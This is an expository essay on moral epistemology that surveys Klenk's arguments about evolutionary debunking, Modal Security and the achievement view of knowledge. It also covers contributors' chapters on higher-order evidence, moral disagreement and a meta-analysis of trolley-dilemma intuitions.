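Klenk takes his objections to simple subjectivism from Albert Casullo. Suppose you believe that your philosophical opinions are reliable because you drink Mountain Dew every morning. Simple subjectivism implies that learning today's bottle was fake would undermine those opinions. It also implies that, if you credit Mountain Dew for your good eyesight, learning that you are short-sighted would not undermine what you think you see. And it would let you protect a belief from bad news about its source by never forming a view about where it came from.

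Michael Bergmann's version is harder to dismiss. He too holds that every believed defeater is a real one, but he ties justification to how a properly functioning mind would respond. He thinks that if you become convinced you are a brain in a vat, you are no longer justified in believing you have hands, because a properly functioning mind with that conviction would drop the belief. Klenk replies that Bergmann's account rests on conflicting intuitions and gives inconsistent results in some cases.

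Some opponents of debunking agree with Klenk about this. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) imagine a student who reads Descartes, concludes that justification requires infallibility, and stops believing that he has hands. They say his reading didn't require him to give up that belief, even if it made him think so, and that the same is true of a student who abandons morality after reading a debunker with a false theory of defeat.

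Objectivism makes the debunkers' task harder, because they need a correct account of defeat on which evolution defeats moral beliefs. Klenk argues that the existing objectivist accounts don't provide one. On John Pollock's well-known account, information undercuts a ground for belief if it gives you reason to doubt that you would have the ground only if the belief were true. The red light in the factory does this, because the wedges would look red even if they were white. But if a moral belief is necessarily true, you could not have the ground while the belief was false. It is hard to see how a fact about evolution could give you reason to think otherwise.

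### Modal Security

Clarke-Doane and Baras turn this difficulty into an argument against debunking by defending a general principle about sensitivity and safety, both now tied to the method you used to form the belief. A belief is sensitive if, using the same method, you would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if the same method could not easily have misled you about this claim or any sufficiently similar one. If you use a bad rule for working out tips that happens to give the right answer for a bill of $9.98, your answer isn't safe, because the rule would have misled you about other bills.

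According to Modal Security, evidence that undermines a belief, rather than suggesting it is false, must give you reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. This fits the standard examples. If you learn that you took a pill that produces beliefs at random, you have reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite, so your belief may not be safe. If you learn about the red light, you have reason to doubt that your belief is sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras also argue that new evidence can't defeat a justified belief unless it gives you reason to doubt that the belief meets the conditions for knowledge, and sensitivity and safety are leading candidates for those conditions.

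Beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive on the usual interpretation of "if it had been false", because such truths could not have been false. A debunker might still ask what we would believe if, impossibly, survival were not good. Presumably we would still think it was good, but this test would also count against many ordinary beliefs. For example, we would still believe there was a table if, impossibly, atoms arranged in the shape of a table did not make one. Moral beliefs about particular people are not beliefs in necessary truths, but they seem sensitive for a different reason. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and we would have thought differently of him.

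A belief can be unsafe because the truth could easily have been different or because we could easily have believed something else. Only the second is possible for necessary truths, since they could not have been different. Debunkers often say that evolution would have given us our basic moral beliefs whether or not they were true. If so, we could not easily have believed otherwise, and the beliefs are safe if they are true. Klenk also expects that people would still agree about moral platitudes if evolution had gone slightly differently.

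Not all debunkers accept this. Hopster points out that Michael Ruse thinks we might have evolved to believe that we should hate our neighbours. If that could easily have happened, our moral beliefs are not safe, and Modal Security cannot be used to defend them against debunking. How easily it could have happened is partly an empirical question, so evolutionary history matters more than Klenk's 2017 paper suggests.

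Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, sets out the argument against debunking as follows:

- Evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.
- Evolutionary explanations of morality give us no reason to doubt that all our moral beliefs are sensitive.
- They give us no reason to doubt that all our moral beliefs are safe.
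- So they do not undermine all our moral beliefs.

He thinks debunkers will struggle to reject the second and third premises. They could refuse to assume that any of our moral beliefs are true, but then they become general sceptics. They could require that moral facts explain our beliefs about them, but he argues that the existing accounts of this kind either bring back sensitivity and safety or imply that realists' moral beliefs were never justified, which would leave nothing for evolution to undermine. So he attacks the first premise, Modal Security.

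### Knowledge as an achievement

Klenk starts from the supposed link between knowledge and justification, and distinguishes two "translation schemes":

- Scheme N: whenever information defeats a belief, it implies that the belief is not knowledge.
- Scheme S: whenever information correctly implies that a justified belief is not knowledge, it defeats the belief.

Klenk says that defenders of Modal Security rely on scheme N. But N supports their principle only if being sensitive and safe is enough for a belief to be knowledge. If knowledge requires something else, you could learn that a belief lacks it without getting any reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. You should then give up the belief, according to scheme S.

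Klenk adopts the view, common among philosophers who explain knowledge in terms of intellectual virtues, that knowledge is an achievement. An archer who hits the target because she shoots well deserves credit for the hit. Similarly, on this view, you know something only if your cognitive abilities contribute significantly to your being right.

Klenk's first example comes from Karl Schafer. Etienne, a crown prince, believes out of arrogance that he is the strongest boy of his age in Paris. He is right, but only because his father has ordered the secret police to let no stronger boy live there. The police are very efficient and the king was always likely to give the order, so Etienne could not easily have been wrong. Still, he doesn't seem to know this. The case does not refute Modal Security, because his belief is not sensitive. If there were a stronger boy, Etienne would be just as arrogant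 and would still believe he was the strongest.

Klenk therefore adds the case of the Geeky Princess. Estrella believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father has decreed that only true mathematical statements may go into it, and his mathematicians never make mistakes. He can also predict which book she will like. Her beliefs are sensitive because they are about necessary truths, and safe because her father would make sure that any book she chose contained only truths. But she deserves no credit for being right, so on the achievement view her beliefs are not knowledge.

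Two conditions play the king's part in the moral case:

- Fixed truth value: some true moral beliefs are true in all possible worlds.
- Fixed content: we hold some true moral beliefs in all nearby worlds because of a factor, such as evolution, that is not to the credit of our cognitive abilities.

If that is all we know about our moral beliefs, Klenk says, we have no reason to doubt that the true ones are sensitive and safe, but we have learned that they are not knowledge. By scheme S, this undermines them. He calls the resulting view the achievement conception of undermining defeat. On this view, information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind by showing that, when we get such matters right, too little of the credit belongs to our abilities.

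If this is right, debunkers don't have to show that moral beliefs are probably false or could easily have been false. Klenk thinks the fear that our basic moral beliefs are untrue is misplaced, since if they are true, they were in a sense bound to be true. He also argues that his view explains the pill and red light cases, because in both, your abilities would deserve little credit even if you happened to be right.

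Klenk adds that Modal Security would make basic moral beliefs impossible to undermine, which should worry anyone who thinks we can be wrong about them. This overstates the difference. If you learned that you had taken a pill that produces moral beliefs at random, you would have reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite. Modal Security would then allow this discovery to undermine all your moral beliefs, including beliefs in necessary truths.

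### Does the princess have to change her mind?

The princess example supports Klenk's argument only if learning about her situation should make her give up her beliefs without giving her reason to doubt that they are safe. Suppose she learns only that she believes the book because it is green. She then has reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe, because trusting books for their colour is generally a terrible method. If she also learns about the decree and the mathematicians, she finds out that her old reason was silly but gains an excellent new reason to believe the book. Neither case is clearly one where she loses her justification in the way Klenk needs.

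Clarke-Doane and Baras raise a similar problem for another example, in which Aya forms beliefs about which numbers are prime by consulting a computer. The computer gives her the same correct answers in every possible world, but she then learns that it has been generating numbers at random. Some philosophers think this discovery undermines her beliefs even though they could not have been false. Clarke-Doane and Baras cite an unpublished manuscript by Klenk among the works expressing this intuition. They reply that trusting a random number generator is not a safe method in general. They also doubt that the case makes sense, because a device that had to output primes would not be random.

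Their reply depends on how we describe Aya's method. It is safe if described as "consulting a computer that always gives these answers", but not if described as "trusting a random number generator". Klenk anticipates this kind of objection to the prince. He admits that nobody has a principled way to say which worlds are near enough, or which claims are similar enough, to count. But he says that his opponents rely on equally contestable judgements when they claim that moral beliefs are safe. That is fair, but it doesn't favour either side. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that the problem makes Modal Security less effective against debunkers than one might hope, but it also weakens the Geeky Princess as an objection to Modal Security.

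### Believing what you don't know

Scheme S is also open to challenge. Clarke-Doane and Baras say explicitly that their argument needs only the link in the other direction. They also describe a case that causes trouble for S. You learn that a mad scientist rolled a die to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and spared you only because it landed on six. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but you should obviously go on believing that you have them. If knowledge requires safety, you have learned that you don't know you have hands, and this does not defeat your belief. (They note that one could reply that a brain in a vat forms its beliefs by a different method.)

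Klenk's main argument for S is that anyone who rejects it must accept beliefs of the form "p, but I do not know whether p", which he considers irrational. Saying this aloud would be odd, but believing it is less clearly irrational than believing "p, but my evidence does not support p", the combination that makes level-splitting hard to accept. You can be fairly confident, on good evidence, that a friend will keep her promise while admitting that you don't know she will. Klenk says he treats justification as all-or-nothing only for simplicity. If we allow for degrees of confidence, learning that a belief is not knowledge might require you to be a little less sure, or just to stop claiming that you know.

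Without S, Klenk can still use the achievement view to argue that knowledge requires more than sensitivity and safety. That would remove one reason for accepting Modal Security. To show that the principle is false, he would still need a case in which learning that you deserve no credit for being right defeats your belief.

### Whether moral beliefs are an achievement

A common objection to the achievement view is that it rules out knowledge from testimony. If a stranger correctly tells you the way to the station, she seems to deserve most of the credit for your being right. Klenk answers that hearers use their own abilities, such as judging whether the time and place make it sensible to trust what they hear. But if using such abilities is enough, moral beliefs may qualify too, since people compare cases, notice inconsistencies and sometimes give up intuitions that don't survive reflection.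 Klenk needs a standard that allows knowledge from testimony but excludes moral beliefs that people have thought about.

Klenk does not claim that evolution debunks morality. That depends on whether evolutionary explanations show that our abilities deserve too little credit for our moral beliefs. He left that question to a book chapter published the same year, *Virtue Epistemology and Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2022). In the article, he asks how debunkers can accept that moral beliefs are sensitive and safe and treat this as a reason to doubt our abilities, even though it might seem to confirm them.

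Klenk defines a cognitive ability as a reliable disposition to form beliefs, one that leads to knowledge and fits together with the person's other such dispositions. The disposition behind our basic moral beliefs may meet this definition. If those beliefs are true and safe, the disposition is reliable, and it belongs to us in a way that the king's decree does not belong to the princess. Its evolutionary origin doesn't rule it out, since eyesight also evolved and we still count sight as an ability.

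A debunker would answer that our eyes respond to what is in front of them, whereas our moral faculty does not respond to moral facts. But this relies on the missing connection between moral facts and moral beliefs, which is the Benacerraf–Field problem again. Clarke-Doane and Baras think that a missing connection matters only because it usually makes beliefs unreliable. If you hallucinate a glass of water, your belief has no connection with any water, and beliefs formed this way are usually false. But when the facts are necessary and cause nothing, they argue, a belief can lack such a connection and still be reliable. To resist this, Klenk has to show that deserving credit for being right matters even when reliability is not in doubt.

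## Answers from the contributors to Klenk's 2020 volume

Several contributors to *Higher-Order Evidence and Moral Epistemology* think the reliability of our moral beliefs is in doubt, but they disagree about how we should respond. Some say we should become less confident or stop relying on moral intuitions, while others say we can keep most of our moral beliefs, perhaps a little less firmly. Joshua Thurow reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2020 and objected to several of the chapters.

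### Becoming less confident because others disagree

In *Disagreement, Indirect Defeat, and Higher-Order Evidence*, Tersman and Risberg (2020) argue that moral disagreement works as an ordinary underminer, like the red light in the factory. They accept level-splitting for the sake of argument, which seems to let your friend's dissent make you doubt your evidence without changing your view about meat, but they deny that it protects your view.

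As Thurow explains their argument, every moral belief rests partly on the belief that the way moral matters seem to us is a reliable guide. Disagreement is evidence against this second belief, so it removes part of the support for the first. They think memory and perception work in the same way. They admit that this is somewhat unintuitive, since we don't usually seem to base what we remember on a belief about our memory. They reply that we mention only the part of an explanation that matters in the context, so we may rely on such a belief without bringing it up.

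Thurow has two objections. Many children have justified beliefs without having any beliefs about how reliable their faculties are. And nobody can turn everything that justifies a belief into a premise, as Lewis Carroll showed in a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows. Then the tortoise asks for another premise saying that it follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. At some point we have to draw the conclusion without adding another premise, and higher-order evidence can cast doubt on that step.

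The first objection is less serious than the second. A child who has never thought about lighting can still learn that a red light is on, and she should then stop trusting the colours she sees. So Tersman and Risberg could drop the second belief and say that disagreement undermines moral intuitions directly. But this reply works only for beliefs that rest on intuitions. If you reached your view about meat through a long argument, your friend's dissent might be evidence that you made a mistake in it, as the drug was in the puzzle about Ferdinand the bull. Level-splitters could still say that this evidence gives you no reason to give up your conclusion.

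Kappel and Andersen (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, focus on mistakes of this kind. They say that when one person believes a claim and another denies it, each has evidence of having made a cognitive error in reaching their view. Both should become less confident unless something defeats this evidence. They prefer this rule to standard conciliationism. It doesn't mention peers or averages, so your friend's dissent can count before you decide whether he is your peer.

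Kappel and Andersen think their account gives reasonable verdicts about moral disagreement without leading to scepticism. One likely reason is that a mistake in your reasoning about meat need not affect your other moral beliefs, whereas doubts about how moral matters seem to us could spread to all of them. However, they assume that evidence of an error should lower your confidence in the conclusion, which level-splitters deny. Kappel and Andersen defend the general account in other work.

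### Experiments on moral intuitions

Norbert Paulo draws on psychology to argue against relying on moral intuitions. He calls a way of forming beliefs "minimally reliable" if irrelevant factors mostly don't affect it and we can explain the cases where they do. Thurow reports that Paulo thinks intuitions are less sensitive to irrelevant factors than many critics have supposed. But they respond to a wide range of them, such as mood, personality and the order in which people read about cases, and we have no systematic explanation of why. Paulo concludes that we have little reason to trust our moral intuitions and that continuing to rely on them is wishful thinking. He thinks setting aside the intuitions we know to be distorted isn't enough, because intuitions go wrong in surprising ways.

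Klenk has reviewed much of the relevant evidence himself. *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Klenk 2021) examines experiments that ask people whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In the Switch dilemma, you can divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of intervening in Switch but not in Push. Researchers call the choice to intervene "utilitarian" and the choice not to "deontological".

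His search produced 53 articles containing 82 relevant studies, which reported effects for 36 situational factors. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.46), or 0.36 after he removed nine outliers. To give a rough idea of the size, if half of people would normally approve of the sacrifice, an effect of 0.36 would change this to about 65% or 35%. Some of the results were as follows:

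| Factor | Effect on utilitarian judgements | Size | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the dilemma in a foreign language | More | 0.39 | 9 | 2,033 |
| Having to do another mental task | Fewer | 0.34 | 6 | 1,218 |
| Being in a good mood | More | 0.39 | 5 | 604 |
| Order of the dilemmas | Fewer | 0.45 | 5 | 1,042 |
| Closer relationship to the people in danger | More | 0.59 | 5 | 997 |
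| Stress | Fewer | 0.41 | 2 | 115 |

The order effect is especially awkward for anyone who trusts intuitions. People who read Push first are more likely to say that intervening in Switch is wrong too, though nothing about Switch has changed.

These averages probably exaggerate how easily circumstances sway us. Klenk found strong signs of publication bias, and nearly all the effects in the articles were statistically significant, which suggests that researchers didn't report factors that made no difference. Only 16 of the 53 articles reported effects across both types of dilemma. The rest found them only in "personal" dilemmas like Push. McDonald and colleagues (2021) also cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which found that bad smells and cleaning products affect moral judgement less than many psychologists have claimed.

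Paulo's argument also depends on which factors are morally irrelevant. In the meta-analysis, a factor counts as situational if it doesn't change which option is utilitarian and which is deontological, and isn't a lasting trait of the person judging. Such factors include stress and word choice, but also whether the agent intends the harm and whether the people in danger are relatives, and many deontologists think the last two matter morally. So Paulo needs some moral judgements to decide which effects are distortions, though the judgement that it doesn't matter which story you read first is among the safest. His best evidence comes from factors that affect only the person judging, such as alcohol or stress, and their average effect was 0.34.

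Intuitions do better on the first part of Paulo's two-part test. If an effect raises approval from 50% to 65%, most people might give the same answer with or without it. The second part requires an explanation, and psychologists have a partial one. According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgements, and slower, controlled thinking tends to produce utilitarian ones. Klenk found that factors that help or hinder controlled thinking mostly had the effects this theory predicts. But the theory doesn't easily explain the order effect, and good and bad moods seem to shift people's judgements in opposite directions.

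None of this shows that we are unreliable about simpler questions. Philosophers designed these dilemmas to set one moral theory against another, so it isn't surprising that people waver over them. We learn little from the results about whether stress or a foreign language could make anyone think that pain is good.

Hutton (2025) offers another reply, about emotions rather than intuitions. He argues that someone with unreliable emotions can still have a reliable habit of forming moral beliefs, because of how reliability is connected with defeaters, or reasons to distrust a belief. For example, a person who gets angry too easily might believe her anger only when she has no reason to distrust it, and then be right most of the time. She would have to notice when something is distorting her judgement, which Paulo would doubt she can do. In *Moral Judgement and Moral Progress*, Klenk and Sauer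 give a related reason for pessimism, arguing that most theories of moral progress assume people have unrealistic control over their moral judgements.

### Wittwer on evolution and the total evidence view

Paulo accepts the independence principle for the sake of argument. Silvan Wittwer asks whether debunkers would do better to reject it. Vavova objected that nobody can show that our moral beliefs are mostly mistaken without relying on moral beliefs. If Kelly's total evidence view is correct, the independence principle is false, and debunkers may rely on some moral beliefs. But our original reasons for our moral beliefs then count too, so debunkers have to show that the evidence as a whole goes against those beliefs.

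Klenk says in his introduction that Wittwer leaves debunkers a way to succeed, by appealing to possible disagreement between moral peers. Thurow's account is more negative and closer to Wittwer's own conclusion that the debunking argument fails either way. If debunkers say that evolution made our moral faculty unreliable, their evidence doesn't carry enough weight. Thurow explains that philosophers disagree about how evolutionary explanations should affect our beliefs, so it is unclear what the higher-order evidence supports, whereas the first-order evidence clearly supports some moral beliefs. If debunkers appeal instead to disagreement with creatures who evolved differently, Wittwer says they have to make inconsistent assumptions about those creatures.

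Wittwer's doctoral thesis, *Evolution and the possibility of moral knowledge* (2018), also rejects the argument from higher-order evidence but defends another debunking argument, so he is not an ally of moral realists. On this argument, we are justified in a belief only if the facts it is about best explain why we hold it, and evolution explains our moral beliefs better than objective moral facts do. Klenk objects that requirements of this kind leave evolution nothing to undermine, and his objection would apply here too.

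### Barnett on unknown reliability

In *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology*, Barnett wants to defend moral beliefs in a way that also works for ordinary people. Many of them know that evolution affected our moral judgements and that clever people disagree about ethics, but they can't follow the technical replies to debunkers.

Barnett's defence relies on the difference between having a 50% chance of being right and having no idea what your chances are. If you learn that a drug has given you a 50% chance of hallucinating, you should stop believing what you see. Most people don't know how to show that their senses are reliable without relying on them, but he thinks they can still trust their eyes. Otherwise almost nobody would have any justified beliefs. He also imagines a layperson who has the mathematics for working out the probability that an electron will be spin up, but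 can't do the calculation. The answer is 50%, but she should say that she doesn't know the probability, which Barnett calls "inscrutable" to her.

Barnett applies this first to disagreement. If you have good reason to think someone is your peer, meaning equally likely to be right, then their disagreement leaves you with a 50% chance of being right, and you should suspend judgement. But he thinks we seldom have good reason to think this in moral disputes. People keep having new thoughts that others haven't considered, so you usually can't tell whether you are in a better position than your opponent, a worse one or an equal one.

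Barnett treats evolution similarly. An evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't rule out a further connection between those beliefs and the moral facts, so debunkers need evidence that such a connection is no more likely than not. Evolution already explains the beliefs, so it would be simpler not to believe in a connection as well. But Barnett thinks debunkers can't reject a connection for that reason alone, because they have accepted, for the sake of argument, moral facts that aren't part of nature and cause nothing. They can show at most that the probability of a connection is inscrutable.

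Barnett concludes that neither disagreement nor evolution usually requires us to give up our moral beliefs. But he accepts that both should make us less confident, since our opponents may be nearly as well placed as we are, and the debunkers may be right. He welcomes this loss of confidence because he thinks it encourages humility and open-mindedness.

Thurow admires the chapter but suspects the argument is too good to be true, because it seems to let you believe something while admitting you can't tell whether your evidence makes it at all likely. He compares this to a basketball player who believes her shot is going in, though she shouldn't, because she has no idea whether shooting like that makes it likely to go in.

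Barnett could reply that a general ban on such beliefs would stop us from trusting our eyes. But having a particular reason to worry about your eyes is different from never having checked them. Suppose you learn that your thermometer came from a box containing some broken ones, and nobody knows how many. You have no idea how likely its reading is to be correct, so you can't put the chance at 50%. It would still be strange to go on believing the thermometer as before. Barnett can say that you should become less confident, but he also needs to explain why you would stay confident enough to believe the reading. If the risk is unknown, it is hard to see how he can know that it is small enough.

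### Tiozzo and DiPaolo on people who ignore the evidence

Marco Tiozzo thinks most people can keep their moral beliefs despite moral disagreement. Klenk reports his view that higher-order evidence defeats your belief only if you come to believe that it is irrational. Tiozzo doubts that such evidence can reduce the support for the belief itself, because he thinks nobody has clearly refuted level-splitting. But the evidence can make it irrational for you to keep the belief, by leading you to consider it irrational. Most people don't think moral disagreement makes their beliefs irrational, so on his view it doesn't defeat them.

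This is a subjective account of defeat, the kind of view that Klenk rejected in 2019. Suppose two people with the same upbringing both believe that eating meat is permissible, and both learn that people like them are poor judges of such questions. If only one of them takes this seriously, the account also has the odd result that she loses her justification while the other keeps his.

Joshua DiPaolo's chapter on fanatics makes this result look worse. He argues that fanatics typically have higher-order evidence against their beliefs, for example because they know of people who have left their communities, but treat it as a threat to their identity rather than as evidence. DiPaolo doesn't decide whether this makes them unjustified. If Tiozzo is right, responding this way might protect their beliefs from defeat.

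### Huemer on sceptical philosophers

Michael Huemer applies debunking to moral scepticism. If learning where a belief came from can undermine it, he argues, we should ask where philosophers' belief in moral scepticism comes from. He thinks it comes from a bias. Philosophers take sceptical arguments seriously about nearly every subject, seem more sceptical about what they study than researchers in other fields are about theirs, and disagree widely about how good the arguments are. He takes this as evidence that the arguments come from an unreliable source.

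Thurow replies that philosophers may only look more sceptical because their job is to examine what other disciplines take for granted. They often use sceptical arguments to test theories of knowledge, rejecting a theory because it would lead to scepticism. He adds that ordinary people are more sceptical about moral claims as a class than about many other things, so philosophers may not be unusual in this respect.

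Huemer's argument creates a difficulty for debunkers. As Klenk points out, if they can keep their own argument from defeating itself, Huemer may be able to use the same solution. But his argument depends on his claims about why philosophers are sceptics, which psychologists would have to test. Even if he is right about the bias, that is only a reason not to accept debunking on philosophers' word. We can still examine the premises for ourselves, as the rest of the volume does.

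### Turnbull and Sampson's version of level-splitting

Margaret Greta Turnbull and Eric Sampson say you can keep a moral belief when someone disagrees with you without being dogmatic. A friend's disagreement might teach you that you assessed your evidence badly, or that your evidence was incomplete or illusory. They focus on the second possibility. You can believe that eating meat is permissible and that you assessed the relevant considerations properly, while accepting that those considerations, as your friend understands them, don't support your view. They say this puts you "between servility and arrogance".

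This is milder than the level-splitting that Horowitz attacked. You don't have to say that your evidence fails to support your belief, so Turnbull and Sampson argue that two of her objections don't apply. Barnett agrees that the combination can be rational, but only because Turnbull and Sampson use a weaker definition of a peer, which doesn't require peers to share the same evidence. If your friend's evidence differs from yours, his verdict on his evidence doesn't directly undermine your verdict on yours. Barnett thinks this defence fails once you know that your friend has the same evidence and is equally likely to be right.

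A similar problem arises even when you and your friend have different evidence. Your friend may say that you have overlooked something about animals, while you think he is relying on a consideration that doesn't matter. You can recognise that his view makes sense given his evidence and still not know which of you understands the issue better. If you have no reason to think you do, it is still unclear why you should keep your belief.

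### Consequentialism, testimony and groups

Three other chapters apply higher-order evidence to more specific questions. Paul Silva argues that objective consequentialists, who judge acts by their actual results, can't be justified in believing even that a massacre is wrong, because its long-term effects could easily turn out to be good, just as a lottery ticket could easily win. Thurow replies that consequentialists could instead judge acts by their expected results, or believe only that the massacre is probably wrong.

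Lee, Robson and Sinclair argue in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence* that even if you shouldn't adopt a moral view just because somebody tells you it is true, their word can still be a reason to doubt a view you already hold. They tentatively make an exception for what they call a "moral bastard", such as someone who reliably judges that eating meat is wrong but eats only steak and invests in factory farms.

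J. Adam Carter and Dario Mortini assume, as Klenk does in his later work, that knowledge is an achievement. They argue that if this is true of moral knowledge, higher-order evidence can very easily defeat groups' moral knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who thinks groups know much about morality.

### Clarke-Doane on what to believe

Nearly all the contributors assume that once we know which beliefs are justified, we will know what to believe. Justin Clarke-Doane denies this. Suppose everyone agreed that, given your upbringing, you are not justified in believing that eating meat is permissible. He says we could have used other concepts, such as justification*, under which higher-order evidence counts differently. Your belief might be unjustified but justified*, and you would still have to decide which of the two should guide you.

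Clarke-Doane thinks that you can know everything about what is justified and still sensibly ask what to believe. Klenk compares this to G. E. Moore's open-question argument in ethics. Moore argued that however fully you describe something in factual terms, you can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

An obvious reply is that asking what to believe is asking what we would be justified in believing, so justification isn't one option among many. But somebody who used the other concept could say the same about justification*, and preferring ours because it is more justified would beg the question. Thurow reports that Clarke-Doane thinks more epistemology won't help and that we need practical reason instead. But there could be rival concepts of practical reason too, so the same problem may arise again. He might answer that we settle a practical question by making a decision, not by discovering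 another fact. On that view, you and your friend could agree about all the evidence and which beliefs it justifies, and still have to decide whether to keep believing what you do about meat.
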